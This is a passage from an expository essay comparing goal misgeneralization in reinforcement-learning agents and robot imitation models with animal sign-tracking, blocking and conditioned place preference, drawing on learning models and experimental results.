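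Both rules predict *blocking*. If an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, and a second cue then accompanies the first, the animal learns little about the second. Suppose the target value is 2, all weights start at 0 and all saliences are 1. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the goal then changes to a red diamond, its value is already 1 because it is red, so "red" and "diamond" each gain only 0.5.

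| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Diamond" gains 0.5 instead of 1. The blocking is partial because "red" itself had reached only half the target. In the standard animal experiment, the first cue initially appears alone, so it can reach the full target and leave nothing for the second cue to gain.

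Brown and Young saw this pattern in their agents. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger. However, a version of the model that ignored training order fitted nearly as well (an error of 0.153 against 0.151), so order explains little of the overall variation, even though it matters when two goals share a feature.

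### Adding location

The same rule can show how an agent might learn the location rather than the object when both predict reward from the start. Brown and Young did not test this. They put the goal and the agent in random squares, so no place in their mazes predicted reward. This example extends their model to location and uses invented saliences.

Suppose location has salience 2 and the object has salience 1. As before, the target is 2 and the weights start at 0. Each cue's contribution grows in proportion to the square of its salience, so location's grows four times as much as the object's at every step. Learning stops when location contributes 1.6 and the object 0.4. If the object had been the only predictor, its contribution would have reached 2. Psychologists call it *overshadowing* when an animal learns less about a cue because a more salient one accompanies it.

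If an experimenter moves the object, the model agent chooses between the old place, worth 1.6, and the object, worth 0.4. Ignoring the chance that it reaches neither, it goes to the old place with probability σ(1.2), or about 77%. A twofold difference in salience is therefore enough to make the agent clearly prefer the place, even though the place never predicted reward better than the object did.

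The model also suggests why moving the object in a few levels can make such a difference. In those levels, the object's value alone has to reach 2. In ordinary levels, the object and location values together still have to total 2, so the location value has to be 0. The share of levels with a moved object affects how quickly training reaches these values, but not the values themselves.

This fits the large improvement that Langosco and colleagues saw when they moved the coin in just 2% of training levels. It fits less well with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world games, where a very small share of distinguishing levels was not enough even after much longer training. Either learning was extremely slow in those games or something besides competition for value affected the results.

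Competition between "location" and "coin" is also too simple an explanation for CoinRun. The Rescorla-Wagner model describes reward prediction, which is the critic's task, and a critic that values the wall but not the coin looks like a case of overshadowing. But the actor learned to move right, not to stay at the wall. It may never have gone through a similar competition, since moving right requires no visual feature that could compete with the coin.

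Feature competition can explain why an agent learns more about one feature than another, but it does not by itself establish cue capture, in which a feature's learned value draws the agent towards it. An agent could learn little about the coin because it had settled on moving right, without being attracted to anything. Similarly, a rat can learn that a light predicts food and go straight to the food tray without ever approaching the light.

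## Sign-tracking and goal-tracking in animals

When animals learn that a light or lever predicts food, some go to where the food will arrive, and others go to the light or lever itself. Going to the light or lever gains them nothing, and some keep doing it even when it makes them lose food. Psychologists have studied this behaviour since the 1960s, mostly in pigeons and rats.

### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

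In *Pavlovian* conditioning, the reward follows a stimulus whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs received food after a signal such as a bell, and began to salivate when they heard it. In *instrumental* conditioning, also called operant conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike put young cats in boxes they could open only by working a latch. The cats got food when they escaped, and became quicker with practice.

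These definitions describe what the experimenter arranges, but the kind of learning that occurs in the animal is harder to identify. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, point out that in an instrumental task some stimulus, such as the sight of the latch, always comes shortly before the reward. The animal can therefore learn that the stimulus predicts the reward, which is Pavlovian learning. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever may press because pressing has worked before, or because the lever now predicts food and attracts the rat.

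B. F. Skinner, who developed the study of instrumental conditioning, thought that Pavlovian conditioning mainly affected glands and internal organs. His standard examples of instrumental behaviour were rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking lit discs, called keys. It turned out that Pavlovian conditioning alone can produce both.

### Pigeons that peck at a light

Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, briefly lit a key and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whether or not the pigeon had pecked the key. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 birds pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and that most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Researchers call the procedure *autoshaping* because the birds start pecking without step-by-step training.

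Accidental reward cannot explain a bird's first peck, since there was no earlier peck to reward. Once the bird had pecked, food that happened to come just afterwards might have rewarded the pecking. The light also had to come before the food. Pigeons in comparison groups that received the food first, or received food and light at unrelated times, did not reliably start pecking.

In 1969, Williams and Williams ruled out accidental reward more thoroughly. They lit the key for 6 seconds and then gave grain, but a peck while it was lit cancelled the grain on that trial. This procedure is called *omission training* or negative automaintenance. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other pigeons, which had earlier received food for pecking, continued to peck for more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014),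 in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only one bird in the main experiment collected more than 90% of the available food.

The consequences of pecking could redirect the pigeons' pecks much more easily than stop them. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two kinds of trial in the same birds. A peck at a red key cancelled the food, while a peck at a white key made no difference, and food followed the two keys equally often. The pigeons responded to this difference but didn't stop pecking the red key. Williams and Williams had also tried adding a second key that lit up at the same time and that the birds could peck without losing the food. The birds mostly pecked this second key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles, the birds soon switched too.

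*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) tested whether pecking depended on what a cue predicted or on what the peck achieved. One key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was due. The pigeons pecked on food trials and held back on shock trials, so they lost food and received shocks they could have avoided. Birds that acted on the consequences of pecking would have done the opposite, so it is hard to see how reward for pecking could have produced this pattern.

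An animal that approaches a signal far from the food can lose some of the food even if no rule penalizes the approach. Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins, who introduced the term *sign-tracking* in 1974, put the light and the feeder far apart in a long box and made the food available only briefly. Their pigeons ran to the light, pecked it, and often returned too late to get all the food, which they could have done by waiting at the feeder.

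Researchers disagree about how much food pigeons will give up in omission training. Sanabria and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Williams and Williams's much later and found far less pecking, no more than one might see after a light has stopped predicting food. This may be because Williams and Williams turned the light off as soon as the bird pecked it, while Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed time. Lesaint and colleagues suggest instead that the two laboratories happened to have different kinds of pigeon. No one has tested the two explanations against each other in the same birds.

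### The lever and the cup

In the usual experiment with rats, each trial starts when a lever slides out of the wall of the box. After 8 or 10 seconds the lever retracts, and a food pellet drops into a cup elsewhere in the box. Pressing the lever has no effect on the food.

In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization* (2025), Townsend and Smith gave 40 rats twelve sessions of this kind. Each session had 25 trials with the food lever and 25 with a second lever that was not followed by food. The rats pressed the food lever much more often than the other, so they were not simply attracted to any lever that moved.

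Rats that approach the lever are called *sign-trackers*. They may sniff, grab or bite it, and they go to the cup once the food arrives. *Goal-trackers* go to the cup as soon as the lever appears. Some rats alternate between the two behaviors.

The "goal" in goal-tracking is the place where food is delivered. The word doesn't imply that the rat has an aim or a plan. A rat might go to the cup because it expects food there, or because the cup itself has become attractive after holding food so often.

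Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) report in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food. The two groups differ in how they respond to the lever.

Whether an animal sign-tracks also depends on the cue. In an experiment by Cleland and Davey that Lewon and Domjan describe, rats approached a light that predicted food, but went to the food cup when the cue was a clicking sound. The reward affects the form of the behaviour too, and rats often treat the cue somewhat as they would treat the reward. In the first autoshaping experiment with rats, they licked and gnawed a lever that predicted food, but sniffed and pawed one that predicted rewarding brain stimulation.

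### Why a cue might become attractive

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of *incentive salience* is the most influential explanation. In this theory, a cue that predicts reward can also become something the animal wants, but it doesn't have to. A goal-tracker can therefore learn that the lever predicts food without being drawn to the lever.

Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In trained sign-trackers, the lever's appearance triggers a burst of dopamine, while in goal-trackers it triggers little or none. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Flagel and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocked dopamine receptors during training, then tested them without it. Sign-tracking was still weak in the test, so the drug had impaired learning. Goal-tracking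 was no longer weak, which suggests that the drug had only prevented those rats from showing what they had learned.

A rival theory treats dopamine as a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. As an animal learns, this signal should move from the food to the cue. This happens in sign-trackers, but in goal-trackers the dopamine response to the food persists. Heck and colleagues take this as evidence that prediction error is not a complete account of dopamine, since goal-trackers also learn that the cue predicts food. The theories can be combined if prediction errors make cues attractive and goal-trackers learn mainly in some other way.

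### A pull towards the cue

In 2006, Peter Dayan and colleagues proposed a general model of how Pavlovian and instrumental learning compete, using omission training as an example. The instrumental part learns how much reward each action brings. The Pavlovian part adds a tendency to approach the cue, and this tendency is stronger when the cue predicts more reward.

A simplified version shows how this can keep a pigeon pecking. Let the food be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the bird pecks. Holding back earns 1 and pecking earns 0, so instrumental learning favours holding back by 1. Food follows the light only on trials without a peck, so the light predicts an average reward of 1 − *p*. If the Pavlovian part has weight ω and the instrumental part has weight 1 − ω, the bird tends to peck when

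ω(1 − *p*) > 1 − ω

A bird that never pecked would always get food after the light, which would make the light as attractive as possible. A bird that always pecked would never get food, and the light would lose its attraction. Between these extremes, the two sides balance at

*p* = 2 − 1/ω

With ω at two thirds, the bird pecks on half the trials and loses half the food, and with ω at one half or less, it stops pecking. So pecking can persist indefinitely even though the bird has learned exactly how much food it loses by pecking, because each trial without a peck makes the light more attractive again.

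### Values attached to features

Lesaint and colleagues built a more detailed model to explain why some rats go to the lever and others to the cup. It combines a *model-based* system and a *model-free* system. The model-based system learns which situation each action leads to and where the reward is, and uses this knowledge to look ahead. The model-free system learns a value for each feature of the surroundings, such as the lever or the cup, and favours actions directed at features with high values, without looking ahead.

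For an action *a* in situation *s*, the combined score is

P(s, a) = (1 − ω)A(s, a) + ωV(f(s, a))

A(s, a) is the model-based *advantage*, which is 0 for the best available action and negative for worse ones. The function f gives the feature the action is directed at, and V is that feature's learned value. The choice of action is partly random, but actions with higher scores are more likely.

After each action, the model-free system updates the feature's value:

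V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward just received, V′ is the value of the best feature the animal could turn to next, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is a reward prediction error. Because the value belongs to the feature, it carries over to every situation where that feature appears.

The cup is there all the time, so a rat that visits it between trials finds it empty, and the cup's value falls. The lever keeps its value because it is present only when food is about to come. Cinotti and colleagues model the empty visits by reducing the cup's value by 1% after a short pause between trials and by 10% after a long one.

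The model-based system, by contrast, assigns a higher value to going straight to the cup, because this saves a step. With γ at 0.8, as in Cinotti and colleagues' simulations, the food is worth 0.64 when the lever appears if the rat goes straight to the cup and 0.512 if it engages with the lever first, so the advantage of going to the lever is −0.128.

Suppose the lever has reached a feature value of 0.6 and the cup 0.2, both invented numbers. If the rat chooses only between lever and cup, and its choices are as random as in the simulations, then in the model it goes to the lever about 88% of the time when ω is 0.8 and about 38% when ω is 0.1. Rats that have learned the same facts can therefore behave differently because they weight the two systems differently.

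The model also predicts that shorter pauses between trials produce more goal-tracking, because the rat has less time to find the cup empty. Lee and colleagues later confirmed this. But as Cinotti and colleagues acknowledge, the prediction comes entirely from the model-free system, so its success isn't strong evidence that animals combine two systems.

### How well the model fits pigeons

Lesaint and colleagues applied almost the same model to omission training. Simulated pigeons with a high ω kept pecking and lost nearly half of the 50 rewards available in each session, while those with a low ω soon stopped pecking. The model also reproduced the switch to the harmless key. That key ends up with the higher value because food always follows it, whereas food follows the harmful key only when the bird does not peck it.

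In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, a third key stayed lit between trials. Pigeons pecked it when it was the only key, but mostly ignored it when another key lit up just before food. The model explains this the same way it explains the rats' preference for the lever over the cup, since a key that is lit all the time is usually not followed by food.

These successes are less impressive than they may seem, because the researchers chose the parameters by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern. They also added an assumption, not needed in the rat model, that when a bird is standing at the key, the key's value favours pecking but not holding back. Without this assumption, the key's value would favour both actions equally, and the model-based system would make the bird hold back. Lesaint and colleagues base the assumption on experiments in which people find it harder to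 withhold an action than to perform one. The assumption is plausible, but the model depends on it to explain why birds peck even when pecking loses them food.

Heck and colleagues report that rats often respond more strongly to a cue that food follows only some of the time than to one that food always follows. The unreliable cue brings less reward on average, so something other than average reward must add to its attraction. Omission training also makes the light unreliable, which might partly explain why pigeons keep pecking it.

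### Looking instead of approaching

Researchers have looked for the same individual differences in people by tracking their eyes. In one experiment, 129 men lay in a brain scanner while a tone played and a pattern appeared on one side of a screen. A picture of the money they would win or lose then appeared on the other side. Some men looked more at patterns that predicted wins, and others at the place where the win would appear. The researchers ranked the men by their tendency to look at winning patterns and compared the top third with the bottom third.

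The sign-trackers' brain activity reflected reward prediction errors, as expected from model-free learning. The researchers did not detect this signal in the goal-trackers, who had a stronger signal for surprise about which outcome came next, regardless of its value. That kind of error is useful for learning a model of which events follow which.

The eye movements fit this division less well. A model in which uncertainty guides gaze fitted the goal-trackers better than one in which learned value guides it, but neither model was clearly better for the sign-trackers. The men lost no money by looking at a pattern, so the experiment concerns attraction and not persistence despite a loss.

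Experiments on people vary a good deal in what they count as sign-tracking. Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024), in *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, found 48 studies that used many different methods, and some didn't use the term at all. They conclude that people show both sign-tracking and goal-tracking, but that the field needs better validated tests.

### How inflexible sign-tracking is

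After the twelve training sessions, Townsend and Smith divided their rats into two groups of 20. For one group, pressing the lever now cancelled the food. For the other, the food stopped altogether, which psychologists call *extinction*. Over five sessions, lever presses fell similarly in both groups.

In video recordings, rats in extinction lost interest in the lever and spent most of their time on other things, while most rats under the omission rule still directed at least 80% of their behaviour at it. This difference did not appear in the press counts. The rats under omission bit and grabbed the lever less and sniffed or watched it more. A press registered only if the rat applied 25 grams of force, so a rat could stay close to the lever without losing its food.

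Townsend and Smith describe this as persistent sign-tracking, and the rats clearly did stay attracted to the lever. But they mostly stopped losing food because of it, since a rat that sniffs the lever without pressing it still gets fed. Their measure of engagement also included merely staring at the lever from across the box. Rats still made some presses that lost them food under the omission rule, but some presses also remained in extinction, so the remaining presses don't prove that the lever's attraction outweighed the loss of food.

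The two groups also differed in whether the lever still predicted food. Under the omission rule, food followed the lever whenever the rat did not press it, while in extinction food never came. Under the feature-value model, we would expect attraction to the cue to last as long as it predicts food and then fade.

Heck and colleagues describe sign-trackers as less flexible than goal-trackers, citing experiments in which they kept approaching the cue after the food had stopped or become less appealing. Sign-tracking can also resist blocking, meaning that animals can learn to approach a new cue even when it appears alongside one that already predicts the food. But Townsend and Smith cite recent experiments in which rats did sign-track less after the food was paired with illness, provided the illness occurred where the rats were tested. Some of the apparent inflexibility may therefore come from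 how researchers changed the food's value.

It is also unclear which learning process makes sign-trackers persist. Moin Afshar and colleagues (2023) found that sign-tracking is associated with stronger model-free learning in both instrumental and Pavlovian tasks, which fits the idea that sign-trackers have a high ω. But Degni and colleagues (2026), whose work Heck and colleagues summarize, used a task that measures how Pavlovian cues affect actions learned separately. Their modelling suggests that sign-trackers update the values of cues more slowly and do not give those values more weight.

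Slow updating would explain why an animal keeps approaching a cue for a while after the food has stopped. It explains less convincingly why pigeons keep pecking for more than 1,000 trials under an omission rule, since even a slow learner should have stopped by then. The two kinds of persistence may have different causes.

Pigeons move their pecks to a harmless key, and rats learn to handle a lever more gently, so "inflexible" is too broad a word for these results. The attraction to the cue seems hardest to change, at least while the cue still predicts reward.

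### Four criteria for cue capture

Not all sign-tracking is *cue capture*, in which a cue's learned value draws an animal towards it even where this costs reward. A rat that bites the lever and still collects every pellet loses nothing. The experiments suggest four criteria for the stronger claim:

1. The cue comes before the reward and predicts it. Brown and Jenkins's pigeons pecked reliably only if the light came before the food.
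2. The cue lies apart from the place of delivery. If the lever were inside the food cup, a sign-tracker and a goal-tracker would go to the same spot.
3. The animal doesn't need to approach the cue to get the reward. Otherwise, ordinary instrumental learning could explain the approach.
4. The approach persists when it costs reward. The cost can come from a rule, as in omission training, or from distance, as in the long box. The animal also needs enough experience of the loss to learn from it, because a few costly approaches just after the rules change could be nothing more than slow learning.

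## Where the comparison with cue capture holds and where it fails

The four criteria come from experiments that put the signal for food in one place and the food in another. Nobody designed CoinRun or Maze to create that separation, and Langosco and colleagues never mention sign-tracking or Pavlovian learning, so the comparison is an interpretation of their results. The parallel they draw with living things is evolution, which favours whoever leaves the most descendants but has produced humans who care more about things like food and love. Brown and Young come closer by relating their agents to the Rescorla-Wagner model, but no place in their mazes predicted reward.

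### The corner as a food cup

The main difficulty appears when one matches the parts of the rat experiment to the parts of the games.

| Rat experiment | CoinRun | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Food pellet | Coin | Cheese |
| Cup where the pellet arrives | Right-hand end of the level | Top-right corner |
| Lever that appears before the food | Nothing separate | Nothing separate |
| Pause between trials, when the cup is empty | None | None |

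A rat that goes to the cup when the lever appears is goal-tracking. The maze mouse that heads for the top-right corner and the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level resemble goal-trackers because they go where their reward used to arrive. Neither game has a cue like the lever for a sign-tracker to approach.

But goal-tracking can have more than one cause. In the feature-value model, visits to the empty cup between trials lower its value, so shorter pauses favour goal-tracking. Cinotti and colleagues suggest that with short enough pauses, a whole population might goal-track even if its members still differed in how they learned. Procgen training has no pauses. The episode ends when the agent touches the coin, and the agent is almost never at the end of a training level without one, so nothing lowers the value of the place. Learned value could therefore draw an agent there, even though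 the behaviour would count as goal-tracking.

The timing also fits the analogy in CoinRun, but less well in the maze. CoinRun's end wall comes into view shortly before the agent collects the coin, much as the lever appears shortly before the food. The corner of a maze is visible from the first frame onward, however far the agent is from the cheese, so it indicates where the reward will be but not when. Williams and Williams's pigeons mostly ignored a constantly lit key once another key lit up just before the food.

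The coin is the best candidate for a reward cue in CoinRun, because the agent can see it before touching it and touching it always brings the reward. An agent prone to cue capture should have been drawn to the coin, yet this one ran past it. The more salient wall may have overshadowed the coin, but then feature salience explains the behaviour and the comparison with sign-tracking adds little.

### An approach that training rewarded

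In the lever experiment, the food comes whatever the rat does, so reward for approaching the lever can't easily explain why the rat approaches it. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the agent got the coin only by going to the end, so training would have strengthened the moves that took it there. Instrumental learning is enough to explain the result.

Lewon and Domjan point out that an instrumental task also contains some stimulus that regularly comes before the reward. The agent may have become attracted to the end wall as well as learning to run right. But both would take it to the same place, so its arrival there is no evidence of attraction.

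Once an experimenter moves the coin, the agent no longer needs to go to the end. Its behaviour still doesn't meet the criterion that approach be unnecessary, because the agent learned it when it was necessary, and a habit doesn't become cue capture when it stops being useful. Williams and Williams, by contrast, trained pigeons under the omission rule from the start, and most kept pecking although it had never brought them food.

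### Persistence in a network that has stopped learning

A mouse that goes to an empty corner loses 10 points, and it will do the same in the mazes that follow. Its resemblance to an animal that keeps approaching a cue even when it loses by doing so is superficial, because the network has fixed weights and no memory and can't learn from these losses. Its behaviour in the thousandth test level is therefore no more persistent than in the first.

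A pigeon that still pecks after 1,000 trials of omission training has lost food many times and could have learned from each loss. The CoinRun agent is more like an animal tested once, just after the rules change, and then replaced with an identical animal that knows nothing of the change, so its behavior is not resistance to extinction. Memory alone would not have helped much. The network that Shah and colleagues trained had memory, but in training the coin was always at the end of the level and reaching it ended the episode, so the network had no practice at responding when the end was empty.

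Training runs in which the object sometimes moves are a fairer comparison, because lost reward then changes the agent's weights. A few moved coins greatly weakened the CoinRun agents' habit, but in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, ordinary training left the habit in place until moved cheeses were fairly common. The feedback against the mouse's habit was weak, since a habit that fails in 1% of levels loses at most about 1% of the reward. In omission training, by contrast, a peck at the lit key always cancelled the pigeon's food. The mouse's persistence therefore looks more like slow learning about rare losses than like capture.

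### Places that become attractive

Researchers have a standard way of showing that a place where reward arrived can attract an animal. The requirement that a cue lie apart from the reward helps an observer distinguish two kinds of approach, but it doesn't rule out this attraction.

McKendrick and Graziane (2020), in *Drug-Induced Conditioned Place Preference and Its Practical Use in Substance Use Disorder*, describe how researchers test for a *conditioned place preference*. The apparatus has two or three compartments with different wall patterns and floors. The animal first explores all of them, and the researchers record how long it spends in each. They then inject it with a drug and confine it to one compartment. In other sessions, a few hours apart or on alternate days, they give it a drug-free injection and confine it to another. On the test day, the animal gets no drug and can move freely.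 If it now spends more time in the drug compartment than it did at first, it shows a conditioned place preference.

The animal does nothing to obtain the drug, so the experimenters never reward it for approaching the compartment. McKendrick and Graziane compare the later approach to sign-tracking. This comparison is the best support for extending the idea from levers to places, and it applies to people too. Childs and de Wit gave volunteers 20 milligrams of amphetamine in one room and a placebo in another. How the volunteers felt on the drug predicted how much their liking for the rooms changed.

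Researchers disagree about what the animal learns, however. Huston, Silva and colleagues (2013), in *What's conditioned in conditioned place preference?*, made this disagreement their title. The simplest answer is that the compartment has become attractive because it predicts something pleasant. McKendrick and Graziane discuss several others:

- The drug may accidentally reinforce whatever the animal is doing in the compartment, such as grooming or rearing. Back in the compartment, the animal does it again and so stays longer, without any attraction to the place.
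- The compartment may trigger some of the drug's effects. Cocaine makes animals hyperactive, and if the compartment later does the same, the animal may run out of it more often. A real preference would then look weaker than it is.
- The drug may have relieved something unpleasant. McKendrick and Graziane's own group found that repeated morphine made animals anxious, and that relieving the anxiety with ketamine blocked the place preference.

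Timing can reverse the result. Animals preferred a compartment they entered immediately or five minutes after a cocaine injection, but avoided one they entered fifteen minutes after. Bardo and Bevins (2000), in *Conditioned place preference*, add that the results are hard to interpret when an animal preferred one compartment before it received any drug.

The possibility of accidental reinforcement matters most for CoinRun, because the usual score is time spent in a place. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A time-based score would count this as a strong preference for the end of the level. But agents of this kind run through the end wall when it is permeable, so the solid wall probably kept the agent there while it tried to move right.

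Place preferences also fade if researchers repeatedly confine the animal to the compartment without the drug, usually over many days. The animal can learn that the place has lost its value, which the trained CoinRun agent can't do.

### Attention to places that used to pay

A place can also attract attention without anyone going there. *Statistical learning of anomalous regions in complex faux X-ray images* describes an experiment in which Chelazzi and colleagues asked people to find triangles pointing up among triangles pointing down. The shapes appeared in eight locations, and some locations brought larger rewards than others. Later, the same people looked for letters or digits among symbols, for no reward, and were still more accurate in the locations that had brought larger rewards.

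*Reward-Priming of Location in Visual Search* (Hickey, Chelazzi and Theeuwes, 2014) found a similar effect from one search to the next. After a rewarded search, attention tended to return to where the target had been and to avoid the location of a conspicuous distractor. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Influence of reward learning on visual attention and eye movements*, however, people looked more often towards the side where targets had brought higher rewards only when that side was the left. All but two were unaware that the rewards had differed between sides.

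These biases are much milder than the CoinRun agent's behaviour. People get somewhat better at finding things in one place or look there more often, but they still find targets elsewhere. *The Limitations of Reward Effects on Saccade Latencies* suggests that rewarding a location produces only a short-lived, strategic bias, which people drop when the context changes, whereas the effects of rewarding objects can last for days. There is good evidence that rewarded objects capture attention. In experiments that Heck and colleagues review, people respond more slowly when the display contains a stimulus that predicts a large reward. If objects do hold human attention better than places, people differ from the CoinRun agent, which follows the place and neglects the object.

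A location bias can also form without differences in reward. Jiang and colleagues had people search for a target, such as the letter T, that appeared more often in one quarter of the screen than in the others. People developed a strong bias towards that quarter, although most could not say which one it was. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end and the agent is always rewarded there, so an attraction to the end could come from either fact.

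### How the critic's values reach the actor

Even if the end wall did acquire value, cue capture also requires that value to influence where the agent goes. An agent attracted to places its critic valued highly should have stayed at the permeable end wall, where the critic's estimate peaked, but the agent went through the wall every time.

In the model that Cinotti and colleagues used, a feature's value directly influences each choice, with weight ω. In a trained Procgen agent, the value output doesn't feed into the choice of action, so the corresponding weight is zero. The value output and the actor share most of the network, so the actor could in principle respond to the same image of a wall, but in that case too the agent should have stopped or turned back.

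The wall's value could still have mattered earlier, during training. The usual form of PPO scores each action by adding up the prediction errors that follow it:

δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Each δ is a reward prediction error like the one in the rat model, but calculated from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues set γ at 0.999 and λ at 0.95, so an error 50 steps later counts only about 7% as much as an immediate one. The coin itself therefore does little to strengthen a jump made 50 steps earlier. Most of the jump's credit comes from the rise in the critic's estimate as the agent nears the end of the level.

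Psychologists call a similar effect *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a stimulus that predicts food comes to reward the actions that produce the stimulus. Learned value could plausibly have helped teach the CoinRun agent to run right in this way. In cue capture, by contrast, the cue's value draws the animal at the moment of choice. Once training stops, only the habit built by conditioned reinforcement remains, and a habit of running right would carry the agent through the wall.

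Nobody has run an equivalent test on the corner of a maze. In mazes that Mini and colleagues illustrate, the mouse trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares stopped short of the extreme corner and reached it only after they added the top-right vector. This is mild evidence against a strong attraction to the corner square itself, but not against an attraction to the whole region, since the cheese could be anywhere in it.

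### Keys that come before chests

Langosco and colleagues' game *Keys and Chests* is closer to the rat experiment, because the agent must pick up a key before it can earn a reward, and the key is in a different place from the reward. They adapted the game from the Procgen game Heist, following a suggestion by Barnett. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and the key then appears in an inventory at the top right of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but never for picking up a key.

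The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and the number of keys limited how much reward the agent could get. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. With γ at 0.999, a detour of 100 steps for surplus keys would reduce the discounted value of that chest by about 10%. Occasionally the loss was larger, when the agent seemed to be distracted by the keys displayed in its inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, with chests still unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this because keys were less sparse than rewards and were correlated with them in training.

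The keys meet two of the criteria for cue capture, because they come before every reward and lie in different squares from the chests. Collecting surplus keys also takes time. The comparison fails because the agent could earn reward only by using keys to open chests, whereas a rat can ignore the lever and still get all its food. Picking up a key was a step towards the reward in every training level, so ordinary instrumental learning would have strengthened it, just as it strengthened running right in CoinRun.

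The surplus keys in the test levels are not needed, but here too the agent's weights were fixed, so it could not learn this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did meet surplus keys in training. As in the corner game, they kept a habit that rarely reduced their reward and gave it up when it did so more often.

The agent's attempts to collect the inventory keys are the most striking parallel with sign-tracking in any of these games. These keys are only pictures that the agent can't collect, so trying to do so could never have brought a reward. A pigeon pecking at a light that signals grain behaves in much the same way. A simpler explanation is that the agent has learned to approach anything that looks like a key, and may mistake the pictures for the keys in the maze, which they presumably resemble. This would be a perceptual error, whereas a sign-tracking rat doesn't need to confuse the lever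 with food to find it attractive. Langosco and colleagues report the behaviour only as occasional and give no count, so it is weak evidence.

### Cheese that looks close

The maze network's response to cheese resembles cue capture in another way. If Mini and colleagues are right that visual closeness matters as well as path length, the visible cheese influences the mouse in a way that planning doesn't explain, somewhat as the Pavlovian tendency in Dayan and colleagues' model draws a pigeon towards a light.

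Mini and colleagues also tested each distance on its own. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese predicted with 76.1% accuracy whether the mouse would reach it, and the number of steps predicted this with 75.4% accuracy. Because the two distances are so closely correlated, these results don't show which one matters more to the mouse's behavior.

Even if the effect is real, the mouse is approaching the reward itself and not a signal for it, since it earns nothing until it reaches the cheese. The attraction also doesn't explain misgeneralization, because it pulls the mouse towards what the designers wanted. It would be odd to call this capture, although the same kind of mechanism could in principle draw an agent to something else.

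### Robots that learn without reward

Every version of the cue-capture account relies on learned value, so it matters whether a learner that never receives reward also goes to an object's old place. Robots trained by imitation are an example of such a learner. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. Researchers train it to reproduce recorded demonstrations, and the form of training discussed here uses no reward or critic.

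In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the original tests, objects are almost exactly where they were in the demonstrations, and leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers moved an object, the arm often went to the object's old position. The models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved more than about 0.2 units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still reached for where the bottle had been and closed on nothing.

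*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives a small but clear example. When the experimenters swapped the positions of the fruit named in the instruction and another object, the robot arm grasped the moved fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the original location. When they changed the name of the fruit in the instruction instead, the arm still went for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

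Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared six such models by recording where the gripper first closed. In five tasks, they made the requested object and another object swap places. Five of the models closed the gripper almost only at the old place, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The habit was weaker in a different group of LIBERO tasks with moved objects, where all six models reached the target in at least 71% of episodes, although they completed far fewer of the tasks. When the researchers left the old places empty, π0.5 reached all the objects moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30.

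They then looked for the cause inside π0.5 by blocking one of two routes from the instruction to the arm. One route connects the object's name to its position in the current image, and the other goes from the instruction directly to the movement. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. It never reached the object with the route through the image blocked, but reached it in 64 episodes with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

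So π0.5 locates the moved object and partly acts on that information, but a learned link between the instruction and the old place usually overrides it. Similarly, the network controlling Mini and colleagues' mouse tracks the cheese even in mazes where the mouse goes to the corner. In both cases, training did little to favour the object over its usual place, because the two coincided or nearly did.

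Moving the objects during training seems to help here as well. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a model trained on scenes with every object in a random position and orientation. Its performance fell much more slowly than that of π0.5 as objects moved further from their usual places. But the model also receives the objects' positions as input, so the varied training may not explain the whole difference.

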